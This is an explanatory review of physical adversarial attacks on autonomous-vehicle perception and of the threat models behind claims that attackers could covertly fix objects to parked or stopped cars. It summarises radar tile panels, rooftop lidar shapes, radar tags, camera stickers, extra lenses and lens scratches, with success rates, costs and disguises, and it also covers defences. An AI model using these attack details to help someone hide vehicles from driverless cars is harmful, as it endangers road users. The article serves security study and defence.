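# Covertly attaching adversarial objects to parked or stopped vehicles: threat models for autonomous driving

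## Background: how an autonomous vehicle perceives, and what a threat model states

An autonomous vehicle (AV) uses software to perceive the road and drive, with or without a person on board. The software interprets most of its camera, lidar and radar readings with deep neural networks, which are statistical models trained on large collections of example recordings. These networks make mistakes, and since about 2017 security researchers have increasingly studied how someone could deliberately cause such mistakes by changing something in the physical world, such as a road marking, a traffic cone or the back of a car.

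One branch of that work studies objects fixed to vehicles. Experiments have shown that such an object can make an AV misjudge its surroundings. Some researchers add that an attacker could attach the object unnoticed before a trip, or while the vehicle is briefly parked or stopped at a traffic light. This second claim is an assumption about people, parked cars and streets, so it needs different evidence from the measurements of perception systems that support the first.

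### Three sensors

A camera records colour and texture, so software can read a sign or recognise a traffic light from its image. A single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so software has to infer it.

Lidar measures distance by firing infrared laser pulses and timing their echoes. Since the speed of light *c* is constant, an echo that returns after time *t* comes from a surface at distance *ct*/2. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe how the sensor repeats this at many vertical and horizontal angles to produce a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions, each with the strength of its echo. The point cloud captures shape and position well but almost no colour.

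Millimetre-wave radar does something similar with radio waves, and it keeps working in bad weather and poor light. The transmitter sends a wave whose frequency rises steadily, so the outgoing wave has reached a higher frequency by the time an echo arrives. The difference between the two frequencies grows with the object's distance *d* and equals γ · 2*d*/*c*, where γ is the rate at which the frequency rises. Several antennas side by side receive the echo at slightly different moments, which gives the object's angle. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) point out in *TileMask* that every small patch of a car's surface contributes to the combined echo, by an amount that depends on the patch's orientation to the radar. Raw radar data are noisy, so developers increasingly process them with a neural network too.

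Most developers of driverless vehicles combine these sources, which is called sensor fusion. Some systems fuse the data inside a neural network, while others use hand-written rules to match and rank the results from each sensor. Both designs rely on the assumption that at least one source is right at any moment, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) state in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. That assumption usually holds in bad weather or glare, but an attacker may try to fool every source at once.

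### From detection to braking

An autonomous vehicle processes sensor readings in several steps before it brakes. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, is a convenient example because its code is open source. Its lidar software first uses a detailed map to discard points off the road. It sorts the rest into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight values for each cell, such as the number of points and their greatest height. A neural network then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. The software keeps cells above a threshold (0.5 by default), joins them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster that passes a second check.

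This step, detection, covers a single instant. A tracker then links the boxes across consecutive frames to work out each obstacle's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. A prediction module estimates where each tracked obstacle will go.

Planning comes next, and *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes its three typical layers. Route planning picks the roads. Behavioural planning chooses between actions such as cruising, changing lane and stopping. Local planning turns the chosen action into a precise path, which the control module follows by steering, accelerating or braking.

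An error by a detector does not necessarily make the car move wrongly. If the detector misses a vehicle in one frame and finds it in the next, the tracker may bridge the gap. Security researchers therefore separate a model-level failure, meaning an error in one network's output, from a system-level effect, meaning a change in what the whole vehicle does. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews papers that demonstrated system-level effects. Its database search returned 9,748 papers, of which 21 remained after filtering and close reading. Some of the excluded papers described attacks on an AV but did not report what the vehicle then did.

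Thirteen of the 21 attacked the perception stage. Seven attacked end-to-end models, which replace the whole chain with a single network that maps sensor input to steering and speed. Successful attacks targeted vehicles with sensor fusion about as often as vehicles that relied on one type of sensor.

### Adversarial objects, and where they sit

Suppose a perception model *M* gives the correct answer *y* for an input *x*. An attacker searches for a second input *x′*, as close to *x* as possible, for which *M*(*x′*) differs from *y* or equals a particular wrong answer. The attacker can alter the pixels of a digital image directly, but on a street has to alter the scene so that the vehicle's sensors produce *x′* from many distances and angles as the vehicle approaches. An adversarial object is a physical object shaped, coloured or placed so that a perception model makes an error the attacker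 has chosen.

An adversarial object can be attached to a vehicle. In Zhu and colleagues' attack, objects on the back of a car cause the radar model of an AV approaching from behind to fail to detect the car.

The adversarial object may also lie on the road, so that the attacker touches no vehicle. Cao and colleagues designed their attack, MSF-ADV, for this case, targeting sensor fusion. A sticker changes colour but barely alters a lidar reading, so they changed an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the point cloud. The result was a traffic cone that looks slightly worn. Using recorded driving scenes, they report success rates above 91% across three types of object and the fusion algorithms of two open-source driving systems. They then printed the objects to test detection physically. A real lidar on a real vehicle failed to detect the printed object in 107 of 108 frames,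 and in a miniature set-up both camera and lidar missed it at 85–90% of 20 positions. They tested collisions only in a simulator, where an AV running Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

The cardboard boxes of Wan and colleagues also sit in the road environment, but they exploit the planner. Apollo's planner adds a safety margin around every static obstacle and checks whether the remaining space is wide enough for the vehicle. Boxes entirely outside the lane can shrink that space until the planner treats an empty lane as blocked and the vehicle stops permanently. The team found nine such flaws in three planners, and eight of them could keep a vehicle from reaching its destination. Perception makes no error, because the boxes are where the software places them. The boxes are therefore not adversarial objects by the definition above, and better detection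 would not prevent the attack.

A third approach beams a signal at a sensor and leaves no object in the scene. Cao and colleagues fired laser pulses at a lidar sensor so that it registered points where nothing stood. Replaying known patterns failed because Apollo's network never identified the false points as an obstacle. When the team chose the points based on the network's behaviour, a false obstacle appeared close in front of the AV in about 75% of attempts. In Apollo's simulator, with recorded driving data, the attack made the vehicle stop suddenly in one scenario and stay stopped at a junction in the other.

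The beam requires no contact with any vehicle, but its transmitter must stay aimed at a moving target, from the roadside or a nearby car, for as long as the effect is to last. An attached object or a doctored cone is a passive attack. Once in place, it needs no transmitter or further action, and the attacker can be elsewhere when the AV arrives. However, somebody must first get to the place where the object goes.

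### What a threat model states

Whether any of this is dangerous depends on who is assumed to do it and under what conditions. A threat model states the goal, knowledge, capabilities and access that a security claim assumes the attacker has.

The goal is the outcome the attacker wants. It can be narrow (the AV fails to detect one particular car) or broad (the AV misbehaves in some way). Evidence that an attack achieves a broad goal does not show that it can achieve a narrow one.

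An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the perception system, including the internals of its networks, and can compute which change to the input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker can observe only the system's inputs and outputs. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that most of the attacks they reviewed assume white-box knowledge of the model but only black-box knowledge of the vehicle around it; four papers needed only black-box knowledge of the model as well. Attack papers usually justify assuming white-box knowledge on the grounds that some driving software is open source and that an attacker could buy or rent the same vehicle and reverse-engineer it. This argument has some merit, but reverse-engineering a vehicle turns an inexpensive attack into a demanding one. The review rates white-box attacks as less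 realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. MSF-ADV offers some evidence that a substitute can work, since objects designed against one fusion algorithm fooled another about 75% of the time.

Capability means what the attacker can make or do: print an object, aim a laser, install malicious software. Access means what the attacker can reach, when, and for how long. Papers often confuse the two. The taxonomy sorts attacks under twelve headings, including the attacker's knowledge and capability, but none covers how long the attacker has with the thing to be altered. The taxonomy also notes that papers often leave the threat model unstated, so it had to be inferred from the description of the algorithm.

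The attacker's access to a car can make a large difference, even when the rest of the threat model stays the same. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to hide a car from an approaching AV's radar, knows the radar model fully, and can make the objects and fix them to the car. They describe two kinds of access. The attacker may park their own car on the road with the objects already attached, or secretly attach them to someone else's car before its driver sets out, during a brief stop to park, or while the driver waits at a light.

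The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability are the same whether the car is their own or a stranger's. An attacker using their own car can work at leisure and in private, and the claim requires little more than a car and a stretch of road. If the car is a stranger's, the attacker must reach it and attach the objects in the time available without being noticed by the driver or passers-by, and the objects must then stay in place until an AV comes up behind. The radar measurements support both versions equally well, because an echo does not depend on who owns the car, but they do not test any of these extra conditions. Applying the measured success rate to a stranger's car therefore assumes that the attacker can meet them, and whether the attacker can is the most important question for a covert attack.

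An access window is a period in which an attacker can reach and touch a vehicle. The researchers name three such windows: before a trip, while the vehicle is temporarily parked, and while it is stopped in traffic. These windows differ in length and in who is nearby.

### Carrier vehicle and victim AV

In the example, the attacker attaches the object to one vehicle, the carrier vehicle, to deceive the perception of another, the victim AV. Many papers call the carrier the "target vehicle", which can confuse readers because the software under attack is in the victim AV.

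A carrier can be an ordinary car whose driver has no connection to the attacker or the AV. The company that runs the victim AV then cannot inspect the object beforehand, because it is on someone else's property, so the company must rely on how its own vehicle perceives the road. One AV can also be both carrier and victim, as when someone puts a sticker on its camera lens. In that case the operator owns the vehicle that was tampered with, and could detect the sticker through an inspection or a sensor self-check.

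### Who is there to notice

Vehicles described as "autonomous" differ widely in who is around them. A privately owned car with driver assistance steers and brakes some of the time, but a driver sits behind the wheel. That driver may notice something odd on the car when walking up to it before a trip, and on the road can see a vehicle ahead that the software has missed. Much of the research does not address this difference; Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues deliberately include every degree of automation.

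A driverless fleet has no driver to do either job, and such fleets are no longer small. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and had provided 15 million rides in 2025. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relays a press report of that plan, says the fleet had roughly 4,000 cars that month.

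Using figures from California's regulator, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026 and finds that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove there in the third quarter had no rider aboard. Nobody was in the car to notice an attached object for nearly half the distance, and remote staff helped only occasionally, 161,824 times in that quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Even when riders are aboard, they are a weak substitute for a driver, because they may never have seen the car before and have little idea what belongs on its bodywork.

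These figures describe the victim AV, or an AV that is both the victim and the carrier. If the carrier is an ordinary car, its driver has the best chance of noticing the object, even if the vehicle approaching from behind is unoccupied.

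## Objects attached to another vehicle to hide it

*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, treats missing a real vehicle as far more dangerous than detecting one that does not exist, since a phantom obstacle may cause a needless stop while a missed vehicle makes a fatal collision more likely. Several teams have tried to hide a vehicle from perception software by attaching an object to it. TileMask, a radar attack by Zhu and colleagues, is the most relevant because they tested it on a road and proposed that an attacker could secretly use a stranger's car.

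### How tilted metal changes a radar echo

A TileMask object is a panel of small metal-covered tiles, each tilted at its own angle. Radar waves barely penetrate metal, so a tile blocks the echo from the bodywork behind it and substitutes its own. The tilt determines how strong that new echo is. A perfect mirror would send the whole wave off in one direction. Real metal scatters the wave around that direction, and the reflection weakens further to the sides. Zhu and colleagues model this spread as a bell curve:

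*A*ᵣ = *ε* *A*ᵢ exp(−*θ*² / 2*σ*²)

Here *A*ᵢ is the amplitude of the transmitted wave, and *A*ᵣ is the amplitude of the echo that reaches the radar. *θ* is the angle between the direction of strongest reflection and the direction of the radar. The constant *ε* depends on the tile's area and material, and *σ* describes how widely the material scatters the wave.

When *θ* is zero, the exponential equals 1 and the echo's amplitude is at its peak. At *θ* = *σ* it falls to exp(−0.5), or about 61% of the peak. At 2*σ* it is exp(−2), about 14%, and at 3*σ* it is exp(−4.5), about 1%. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so at these angles the echo has about 37%, 2% and 0.01% of its peak power. Tilt can therefore reduce an echo to almost any fraction of its peak without a radar-absorbing coating.

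The attack depends on how the detection network uses the echoes, because weakening a few of them still leaves reflections from the rest of the bodywork. Zhu and colleagues scored the importance of each small patch of a car's rear by calculating how much the network's confidence would change if the patch's echo dropped to zero or rose to its physical maximum. A few compact areas, usually close to the strongest reflectors, had most of the influence. Tiles covering those areas can distort the pattern of echoes so much that the network no longer recognises a car.

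The team used a radar simulator to search for tile tilts that minimised the network's confidence that a car was present, with penalties for large objects and steep tiles. They varied the car's position, orientation, speed and surroundings so that one design would work throughout an approach and in places they had never modelled.

Comparisons with simpler methods suggest that the pattern matters more than the mere presence of metal. When the researchers attached two flat metal boards at random angles, the network missed the car in 7% of frames, barely more than the 5% with nothing attached. Optimising the boards' size, position and angle raised this to 30%. A general-purpose search method applied to the tiles reached 43%, while a simulated transmitter attack from earlier research reached only 15%. An ordinary metal sign on the back of a car is therefore unlikely to hide the car from this network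 by accident.

### What the road tests measured

For the road tests, the researchers mounted a radar on the front of the victim AV, a Lincoln MKZ. They drove it towards the carrier vehicle, a black Honda sedan, closing the distance from 20 metres to 2 metres. They made ten approaches in each of four settings, which included trees, buildings, passing traffic and pedestrians. The detection software was RODNet, a research neural network that detects objects in radar maps of distance and angle.

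RODNet detected the Honda in 95% of 2,243 radar frames when nothing was attached to it. With two TileMask objects on the car's rear, RODNet detected it in 7% of 2,316 frames, which the researchers report as a 93% success rate for the attack. On average, it detected the car in four of the 58 frames in an approach. Simulations based on 200 recorded street scenes gave a 92% success rate.

The 93% includes frames in which RODNet would have missed the car anyway, so the fall in detection from 95% to 7%, which is still very large, is a better measure of the objects' effect. With the objects attached, RODNet never detected the car beyond 8 metres, but detected it in 20% of frames between 8 metres and 2 metres. Zhu and colleagues argue that 8 metres may be too short to brake in, and that an AV might dismiss a few scattered detections as false alarms. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment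 recorded only what the network detected, not how an AV would respond.

The objects also worked, less reliably, on vehicles and networks the team had not designed them for. The objects designed for the Honda succeeded on a blue Nissan sedan in 88% of frames over 20 approaches. In simulation, they hid two other sedans in 85% and 89% of frames, but an SUV in only 38%, presumably because its rear reflects differently. Objects designed for RODNet succeeded against three other research networks in 50% to 72% of frames.

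This last result matters because it approximates a black-box attack, in which the attacker works from a substitute for the victim's software. However, one of the three networks was a variant of RODNet, and all of them learn from the same kind of radar map, while a commercial system may process its data differently. Zhu and colleagues note that conventional radar processing treats the strongest reflection in an area as a potential object, so a system that also used this processing alongside its neural network might still detect the car.

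The researchers estimate that each object costs about $10, compared with $540 and $1,920 for the transmitters in two earlier spoofing studies. This covers fabrication but not the work of obtaining and analysing the victim's software. Because radar passes through thin paper, they covered the objects with posters to make them look like car signs for pizza delivery. They describe the result as stealthy but report no test of whether a driver or passer-by would notice the signs.

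### Hiding a car from lidar with a rooftop object

A lidar detector identifies a car by the shape of its laser points, so an object that adds points in the wrong places can disrupt detection. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren et al., 2020) studies this using objects on car roofs.

The researchers used KITTI, a public collection of recorded street scenes, and calculated where a lidar's beams would have struck a virtual object on each car's roof. They then added those points to the recordings and searched for a single shape that would hide as many cars as possible. A detector normally proposes several overlapping boxes for one car, so the shape had to lower the detector's confidence in all of them.

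The headline success rate of about 80% applies to one type of detector. The best shapes hid 77% and 81% of cars from two versions of the PIXOR network. The rate fell to 58% for PointPillar and 32% for PointRCNN. Tu and colleagues suggest that PointRCNN resists the attack better because it generates a proposal from every laser point. A nearby car returns so many points that the attack cannot suppress all the proposals, and its success rate close to the sensor was almost zero. An AV with such a detector might miss a distant car but would probably detect it as it got closer.

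How alarming these numbers are also depends on the definition of success. Tu and colleagues counted only cars that the detector had found before the attack, which is stricter than the TileMask measure. But they counted a car as detected only if the predicted box's overlap with the true one was above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Some "hidden" cars may therefore still have had a badly fitting box, which could be enough to make an AV brake.

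An attacker does not need full knowledge of the network to design the shape. On one version of PIXOR, a black-box search that repeatedly tried shapes and observed the detector's output did about as well as a white-box method. An attacker who could not query the target detector would do much worse, since shapes designed for PIXOR hid only 8% of cars from PointPillar. Shapes designed for PointPillar transferred better, hiding 55% of cars from PIXOR.

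Ordinary cargo also caused errors. An unmodified canoe hid 27% of cars from PIXOR, a couch 23% and a chair 14%. After small changes to its surface, the couch hid 69%, although a separate network still classified it as a couch. Unlike the flat metal boards in the radar experiment, some everyday roof loads can hide a car without any attacker, so developers have good reason to fix the weakness even if sabotage is unlikely.

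Tu and colleagues did not build the object or scan it with a real lidar. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) later compared simulated attacks of this kind with physical ones and concluded that simulation is an effective proxy for physical feasibility. This makes the 2020 results more credible in general, but it does not confirm the 80% figure for a real car.

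Poor transfer between detectors has been harder to overcome. *OBJVanish* (2025), which tried to hide people from lidar, found that varying a single object did not produce an attack that worked across detectors. Combining several objects had a stronger effect on most detectors, in simulation and in real-world tests. If the same holds for cars, an attacker who does not know which detector the victim AV uses would have to attach more objects, which would take longer and be easier to see.

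### Radar tags that do not depend on a neural network

In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to corrupt the radar measurement before any network receives it, whereas TileMask exploits what a network has learned. The team made passive tags that absorb the radar wave, reflect it strongly, or change its polarisation (the direction in which the wave oscillates). An absorbing tag can hide an object from the radar, and a reflecting one can mask a real object's echo or create a false object.

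The team tested a 24 GHz radar costing less than $300 in 20 indoor and outdoor settings, with 17 objects that included cars, people, rocks and roadblocks. They report success rates of 97% for attacks on distance measurements, 96% for angle and 91% for speed. An attack on distance counted as successful if the radar missed the object or if the reading shifted by more than 0.9 metres, so the 97% includes objects that the radar still detected. The average error was 1.3 metres.

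Tests of hiding objects are more relevant here. A tag over a rock 3 metres away hid it 88% of the time. A tag disguised as a roadside house-rental sign hid a pedestrian walking in front of the vehicle 89% of the time. A tagged target was hidden 92% of the time when the radar moved towards it at 1 metre per second.

These results come from tests at walking pace and short range. Chen and colleagues give 73 metres as the stopping distance from 96 km/h, but their objects usually stood 4 metres from the radar, and the TileMask approaches began at 20 metres. Neither study shows what a radar would detect at the distance where a fast-moving AV has to start braking. The tags also had to cover at least a fifth of the object's surface facing the radar, which is a large area on the back of a car.

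The absorbing tag also might not affect a modern AV. Zhu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MetaWave, point out that its material works between 18 and 40 GHz, whereas current automotive radars with neural networks normally operate at about 77 GHz. Chen and colleagues expect their method to extend to that band because the same physical laws apply, but the absorbing tag would need a different material and a new test. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the attack on commercial products.

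### Who attaches the object

In the introduction to the TileMask paper, Zhu and colleagues say only that the attacker attaches the objects beforehand, possibly to a car the attacker has parked on the road. They introduce the three access windows later, in their threat model.

The University at Buffalo, where much of the team worked, repeated this list in a public statement on 3 September 2024. Kaiser (2024), in *UB researchers find vulnerabilities in safety of AI in driverless cars*, attributes the list to the researchers, and the statement adds no evidence that covert attachment would work.

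The TileMask study did not test covertly attaching objects to an unsuspecting driver's vehicle. Its road tests reproduced the scenario in which the attacker parks the carrier vehicle. The researchers attached the objects themselves and did not report how long this took.

Their closest test was of how precisely the objects had to be placed. Without precise measuring tools, they placed the objects within a few centimetres of the intended positions, and slightly larger errors still left a success rate of around 80%. They conclude that placing the objects accurately enough on a stranger's car would not be difficult. This removes one obstacle, since an attacker in a hurry could be a little careless, but it does not show whether the attacker would have enough time or whether the driver would see the sign.

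Using a stranger's car creates other difficulties. The attacker needs a car whose body shape suits the objects, given the 38% result for an SUV. A carrier stopped at a traffic light would soon drive away, whereas the road tests used a parked car. The team included different speeds when designing the objects, but that is weaker evidence than a road test with both vehicles moving.

Both the paper and the university's statement suggest insurance fraud, competition between AV companies, and wanting to hurt someone in one of the vehicles as motives. Not all of these require covert access. A fraudster would normally need a stake in one of the vehicles, and so may already control the car that carries the object. A company trying to discredit a rival needs the rival's AV to fail, but can choose any convenient vehicle to carry the object. Only an attacker who wants to harm the occupants of a particular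 car has a clear reason to tamper with that car, so the access windows matter most in that case.

The other studies avoid the problem or barely consider it. Chen and colleagues assume that the victim keeps the radar somewhere secure, such as a locked garage, or checks it routinely, so the attacker cannot touch it. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the details of the sensing software. The attacker puts tags on the obstacle, on a nearby sign or under a drone, and may be able to prepare all of these without approaching an occupied vehicle. Tu and colleagues write that an attacker could place their object on any vehicle, but do not explain how. The object resembles roof cargo, so a driver returning to the car would have a good chance of seeing it.

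Kaiser also reports that the researchers worked in a controlled setting and say their results do not mean existing AVs are unsafe. They assumed that the attacker fully knows the victim's radar detection system. It is possible to get this knowledge, but members of the public are not very likely to have it.

Zhu and colleagues are more confident on this second point, calling the assumption reasonable on the usual grounds of open-source software and reverse engineering. Both descriptions could fit a well-funded specialist, but not a passer-by who needs only $10 and a moment at a traffic light. The transfer results weaken the requirement somewhat, but the attacker still needs a good substitute network and the skill to design objects against it.

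### Defences and later findings

Retraining the detector has reduced the success of these attacks considerably. Zhu and colleagues changed RODNet's training so that it would rely less on a few compact areas of a car. They added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

*L* + *γ* |*W*_I − *W*_U|

*L* is the original loss, *W*_I is the average importance of the most influential 30% of surfaces, *W*_U is the average for the remaining surfaces, and *γ* sets the weight given to the difference. During training, they also randomly altered the echoes from the influential surfaces, which forced the network to learn from the others.

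When the researchers reran the attack on the retrained network in simulation, the attack's average success rate fell from 92% to 34%. For the other three networks, the rate was between 30% and 46%. The researchers still consider 34% dangerous.

Tu and colleagues used a simpler method called data augmentation. They placed random shapes on the roofs of cars in the training data so that the network learned to detect cars carrying unusual loads. This cut the attack's success against PIXOR from 77.3% to 14.4%, even after they designed a new object for the retrained network. Training on adversarial shapes reduced it a little further, to 10.8%. Neither method did much harm to ordinary detection. Average precision, a standard accuracy score, went from 74.4 to 74.9 with random shapes and to 74.0 with adversarial ones. Training on random shapes also reduced the success of the reshaped couch from 69%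 to 12%, so it protects against some accidental errors as well.

Retraining protects only against attacks that exploit the network. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of lidar defences, makes this point about mirrors, which change the path of the laser and so corrupt the raw measurement, whatever detector the AV uses. Earlier work cited there found that a flat mirror could both add obstacles and erase real ones. An attacker with a mirror doesn't need to know anything about the victim's software, so this attack avoids one of the main difficulties of TileMask. MirrorGuard's defence checks whether the returning points could all have come from light that bounced only once.

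For radar, *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) similarly advises developers to check whether a target remains consistent over time and across viewpoints, frequencies and sensors, instead of assuming, as systems usually do, that reflections are natural. A car that is missing from the radar data but plainly visible to the camera would fail this check.

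Zhu and colleagues accept that cameras and lidar can mitigate TileMask. They reply that an attacker could fool those sensors too, as researchers attempted with three fused sensors in 2024, and that an AV in fog may have to depend on its radar. A combined attack would need an object that works on every sensor from the same position on the car, which is much harder to design than TileMask. An attack in fog would need only TileMask, but there would have to be fog when the AV arrives.

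*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and proposed working rules for judging whether a detection error would affect downstream software. Under one rule, an attack must succeed in at least 90% of frames to count as a continuous error. TileMask meets this standard beyond 8 metres, where RODNet never detected the car. At closer range, TileMask's success rate was 80%, so the tracker would have received occasional detections.

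## Objects and damage on the vehicle's own sensors

TileMask and the rooftop objects change how an AV perceives another vehicle. An attacker could instead tamper with the AV's own camera, making the same vehicle both carrier and victim. Researchers have done this with stickers, extra lenses, a small display and scratches. These attacks all assume someone can reach the AV.

### Why a mark on the camera follows the vehicle

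All the light that forms an image passes through the camera's lens, so a mark there can affect every image the camera takes, whereas an object on another car can affect the AV only when the AV encounters that car. TileMask, for example, requires the AV to come up behind the car carrying the panels. In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish attacks that modify an object from attacks that modify a sensor. They point out that an attacker who modifies objects has to know the victim's route in advance and alter each object separately.

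*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes tampering with a camera as vehicle-bound. Because the attack travels with the AV, even a rare effect can matter over time. If, for illustration, a damaged lens had a 1% chance of causing an error each time the AV met another vehicle, the chance of at least one error over 100 independent meetings would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An object on another car that the AV meets once has only one chance to cause an error.

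A vehicle-bound attack also has drawbacks for the attacker. It deceives only one AV, whereas an altered object in the street may deceive every AV that passes. The mark stays on a part that the AV's operator can inspect. Most importantly for the threat model, the attacker must touch the victim's vehicle, whereas in the TileMask scenario they could use their own car.

### Stickers on the lens

A camera focused on the road cannot form a sharp image of a dot on its own lens. The dot appears as a large, faint blur. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, model the effect on each pixel as a mixture:

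new pixel = (1 − *α*) × original pixel + *α* × dot colour

Here *α* is the dot's opacity at that pixel, which decreases with distance from the dot's centre. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the blur more transparent but no smaller, so an attacker cannot reproduce the fine patterns that work in purely digital attacks. The team photographed 50 single dots to learn which blurs a printed sticker could produce, then searched among those blurs for a combination that would change a network's output.

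The researchers had white-box knowledge of the network, ResNet-50, an image classifier that names the main object in a picture. They put stickers on a real camera and filmed a computer keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug from many angles, in five videos of 1,000 frames each. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 52% of frames and the right answer in 27%. With one sticker, it labelled the street sign a guitar pick in 605 frames and recognised the sign in 194.

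Li and colleagues report no comparable videos without a sticker, so some of the errors might have happened anyway. Without an attack, the classifier recognised only 64% of street signs in a standard set of test photographs. It never labelled one a guitar pick, so the sticker clearly caused that mistake. The study did not involve driving, and an AV has a harder task than a classifier because it must locate several objects in each frame.

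In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) designed a sticker to hide every stop sign from an object detector while still letting it find cars, people and other objects. This fault is less obvious than a general loss of vision. They created the sticker's pattern of eight blurred shapes using white-box knowledge of YOLOv5, a widely used detector. They then put the printed patch on a webcam and pointed the webcam at a screen showing recorded drives.

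The detector missed 42% of the stop signs it had found without the patch. A patch with the same number of shapes in random colours and positions made it miss 21%, so about half the effect came from optimisation. The optimised patch also hid 22% of the other objects, compared with 19% for the random one. In most scenes, the detector eventually found the stop sign, but very late. This delay may make the patch more dangerous than the 42% miss rate indicates, because an AV that recognises a sign late has less room to stop.

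The patch also worked against detectors it was not designed for. In digital tests, the average precision for stop signs fell from 82% to 57% with YOLOv2 and from 94% to 55% with Faster R-CNN. An attacker might therefore be able to design a patch using a different detector from the victim's.

Zolfi and colleagues also demonstrated an attack on a Tesla Model X, using plain coloured patches instead of their optimised pattern. With a cyan patch over the front camera, the car's driver-assistance system identified a red traffic light as green, and with a red patch it failed to detect a stop sign. The team presents this as a proof of concept and gives no success rate.

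The demonstration shows that a coloured film could mislead a production car, but not that the selective attack would work on one. In the webcam test, plain red and cyan patches hid more than 90% of stop signs but also more than 80% of everything else, which the researchers compare to blocking the lens completely. A vehicle could more easily recognise such a crude attack as a fault. Han and colleagues note that AVs often disable functions such as automated steering when they detect an obstruction.

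The researchers call their patch "contactless" because the attacker does not have to touch the stop sign, but someone still has to touch the camera. Their example is access through the supply chain, which is plausible for a malicious employee or supplier but has little relevance to an attack during a brief stop on the street.

### Extra lenses and displays

Later attacks place a device in front of the camera. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a lens to mislead software that estimates distance from a single camera. In a simple camera model, an object's estimated distance is inversely proportional to its size in the image. A lens that makes a car look 10% smaller should therefore make it seem about 11% farther away, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11. An attacker can increase the estimated distance with a concave lens, which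 shrinks objects in the image, or decrease it with a convex lens, which can enlarge them.

This is a black-box attack because the lens changes the light before any software processes it. The team tested it against three depth models, using a smartphone camera and a prototype AV. They report average error rates in estimated distance of 11% with concave lenses and 30% with convex ones. In their threat model, the attacker installs the lens while the AV is parked in a public area.

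Han and colleagues instead attach a small transparent display and a second sensor that recognises what the AV is approaching. The display can then show a different pattern for each type of traffic sign and stay blank the rest of the time. This overcomes a weakness of stickers, whose pattern never changes. However, the attack is no longer passive, because the attacker must leave a powered electronic device on the AV.

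### How a scratch can change a distance estimate

SLASH, an attack by He and colleagues that is as simple as a sticker, consists of small scratches on a camera's lens or transparent cover. The scratches have almost no effect in ordinary light. But when a compact bright source shines through them, such as a headlight or sunlight reflected off a car, they scatter the light and create a streak in the image. The streak is long and blurred because the scratches are much too close to the camera to be in focus.

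The streak appears near the light that causes it, so a streak caused by another vehicle's light moves with that vehicle across the image. Depth models, which estimate distance from an image, rely on cues such as outlines, shading and the place where an object meets the ground. A streak across a car alters those cues, and the model has no means of identifying the streak as a lens artifact.

The researchers simulated these streaks and searched for pairs of scratches that would make a chosen vehicle seem closer or farther away. The search requires the outputs of a substitute model and approximate details of the camera, but no access to the AV's own software. The attacker therefore needs less than white-box knowledge, but must still know what kind of model the AV uses.

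The researchers assume that the attacker has unattended access to the camera for about as long as routine parking, servicing or inspection takes. The scratches remain after the attacker leaves, until someone replaces the damaged part. These occasions differ greatly in how long the attacker has and who else is present, and the researchers did not test any of them. They scratched removable covers on their own cameras and do not report how long this took.

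### SLASH on recorded driving

The main tests used 892 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings that includes lidar measurements. He and colleagues added simulated streaks to the images and compared each model's estimates with and without them. They define relative error as

RE = (*d*_estimated − *d*_true) / *d*_true

and measure the attack by the change it causes, ΔRE = RE_attacked − RE_clean. A negative change brings the vehicle closer and a positive one moves it farther away.

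The largest changes, both at night, were −32% for the depth model md4all and +36% for another, DCPI-Depth. These figures measure the change caused by the scratches, not the total error relative to the true distance, because the models already made mistakes with a clean lens. Based on average night-time errors, md4all would place a car 20 metres away at about 23 metres with a clean lens and 16 metres with a scratched one, while DCPI-Depth's estimate would rise from about 21 to 28 metres. Overestimating the distance is more dangerous if the AV is approaching the car, because the AV may brake too late.

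For both headline figures, the team optimised the scratches on the same short sequence of frames it used to test them. A real attacker would have to make the scratches before knowing which vehicles the AV would meet, so in a second experiment the team optimised scratches on one set of scenes and tested them on others. The table gives the night-time results.

| Depth model | Random scratches | Optimised, same sequence (closer / farther) | Optimised, new scenes (closer / farther) |
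|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −8% | −29% / +9% | −25% / +3% |
| md4all | −3% | −32% / +23% | −12% / +28% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6% | −9% / +36% | −6% / +22% |

The new-scene results are more relevant to a covert attack. On new scenes, the two largest effects fall from 32% to 12% and from 36% to 22%, although other combinations still reach 25% closer and 28% farther. For md4all, the farther result is higher on new scenes because the second experiment used differently optimised scratches. Across day and night, scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect on unfamiliar vehicles, but this requires the vehicle to appear at a distance and angle similar to those used to design the scratches.

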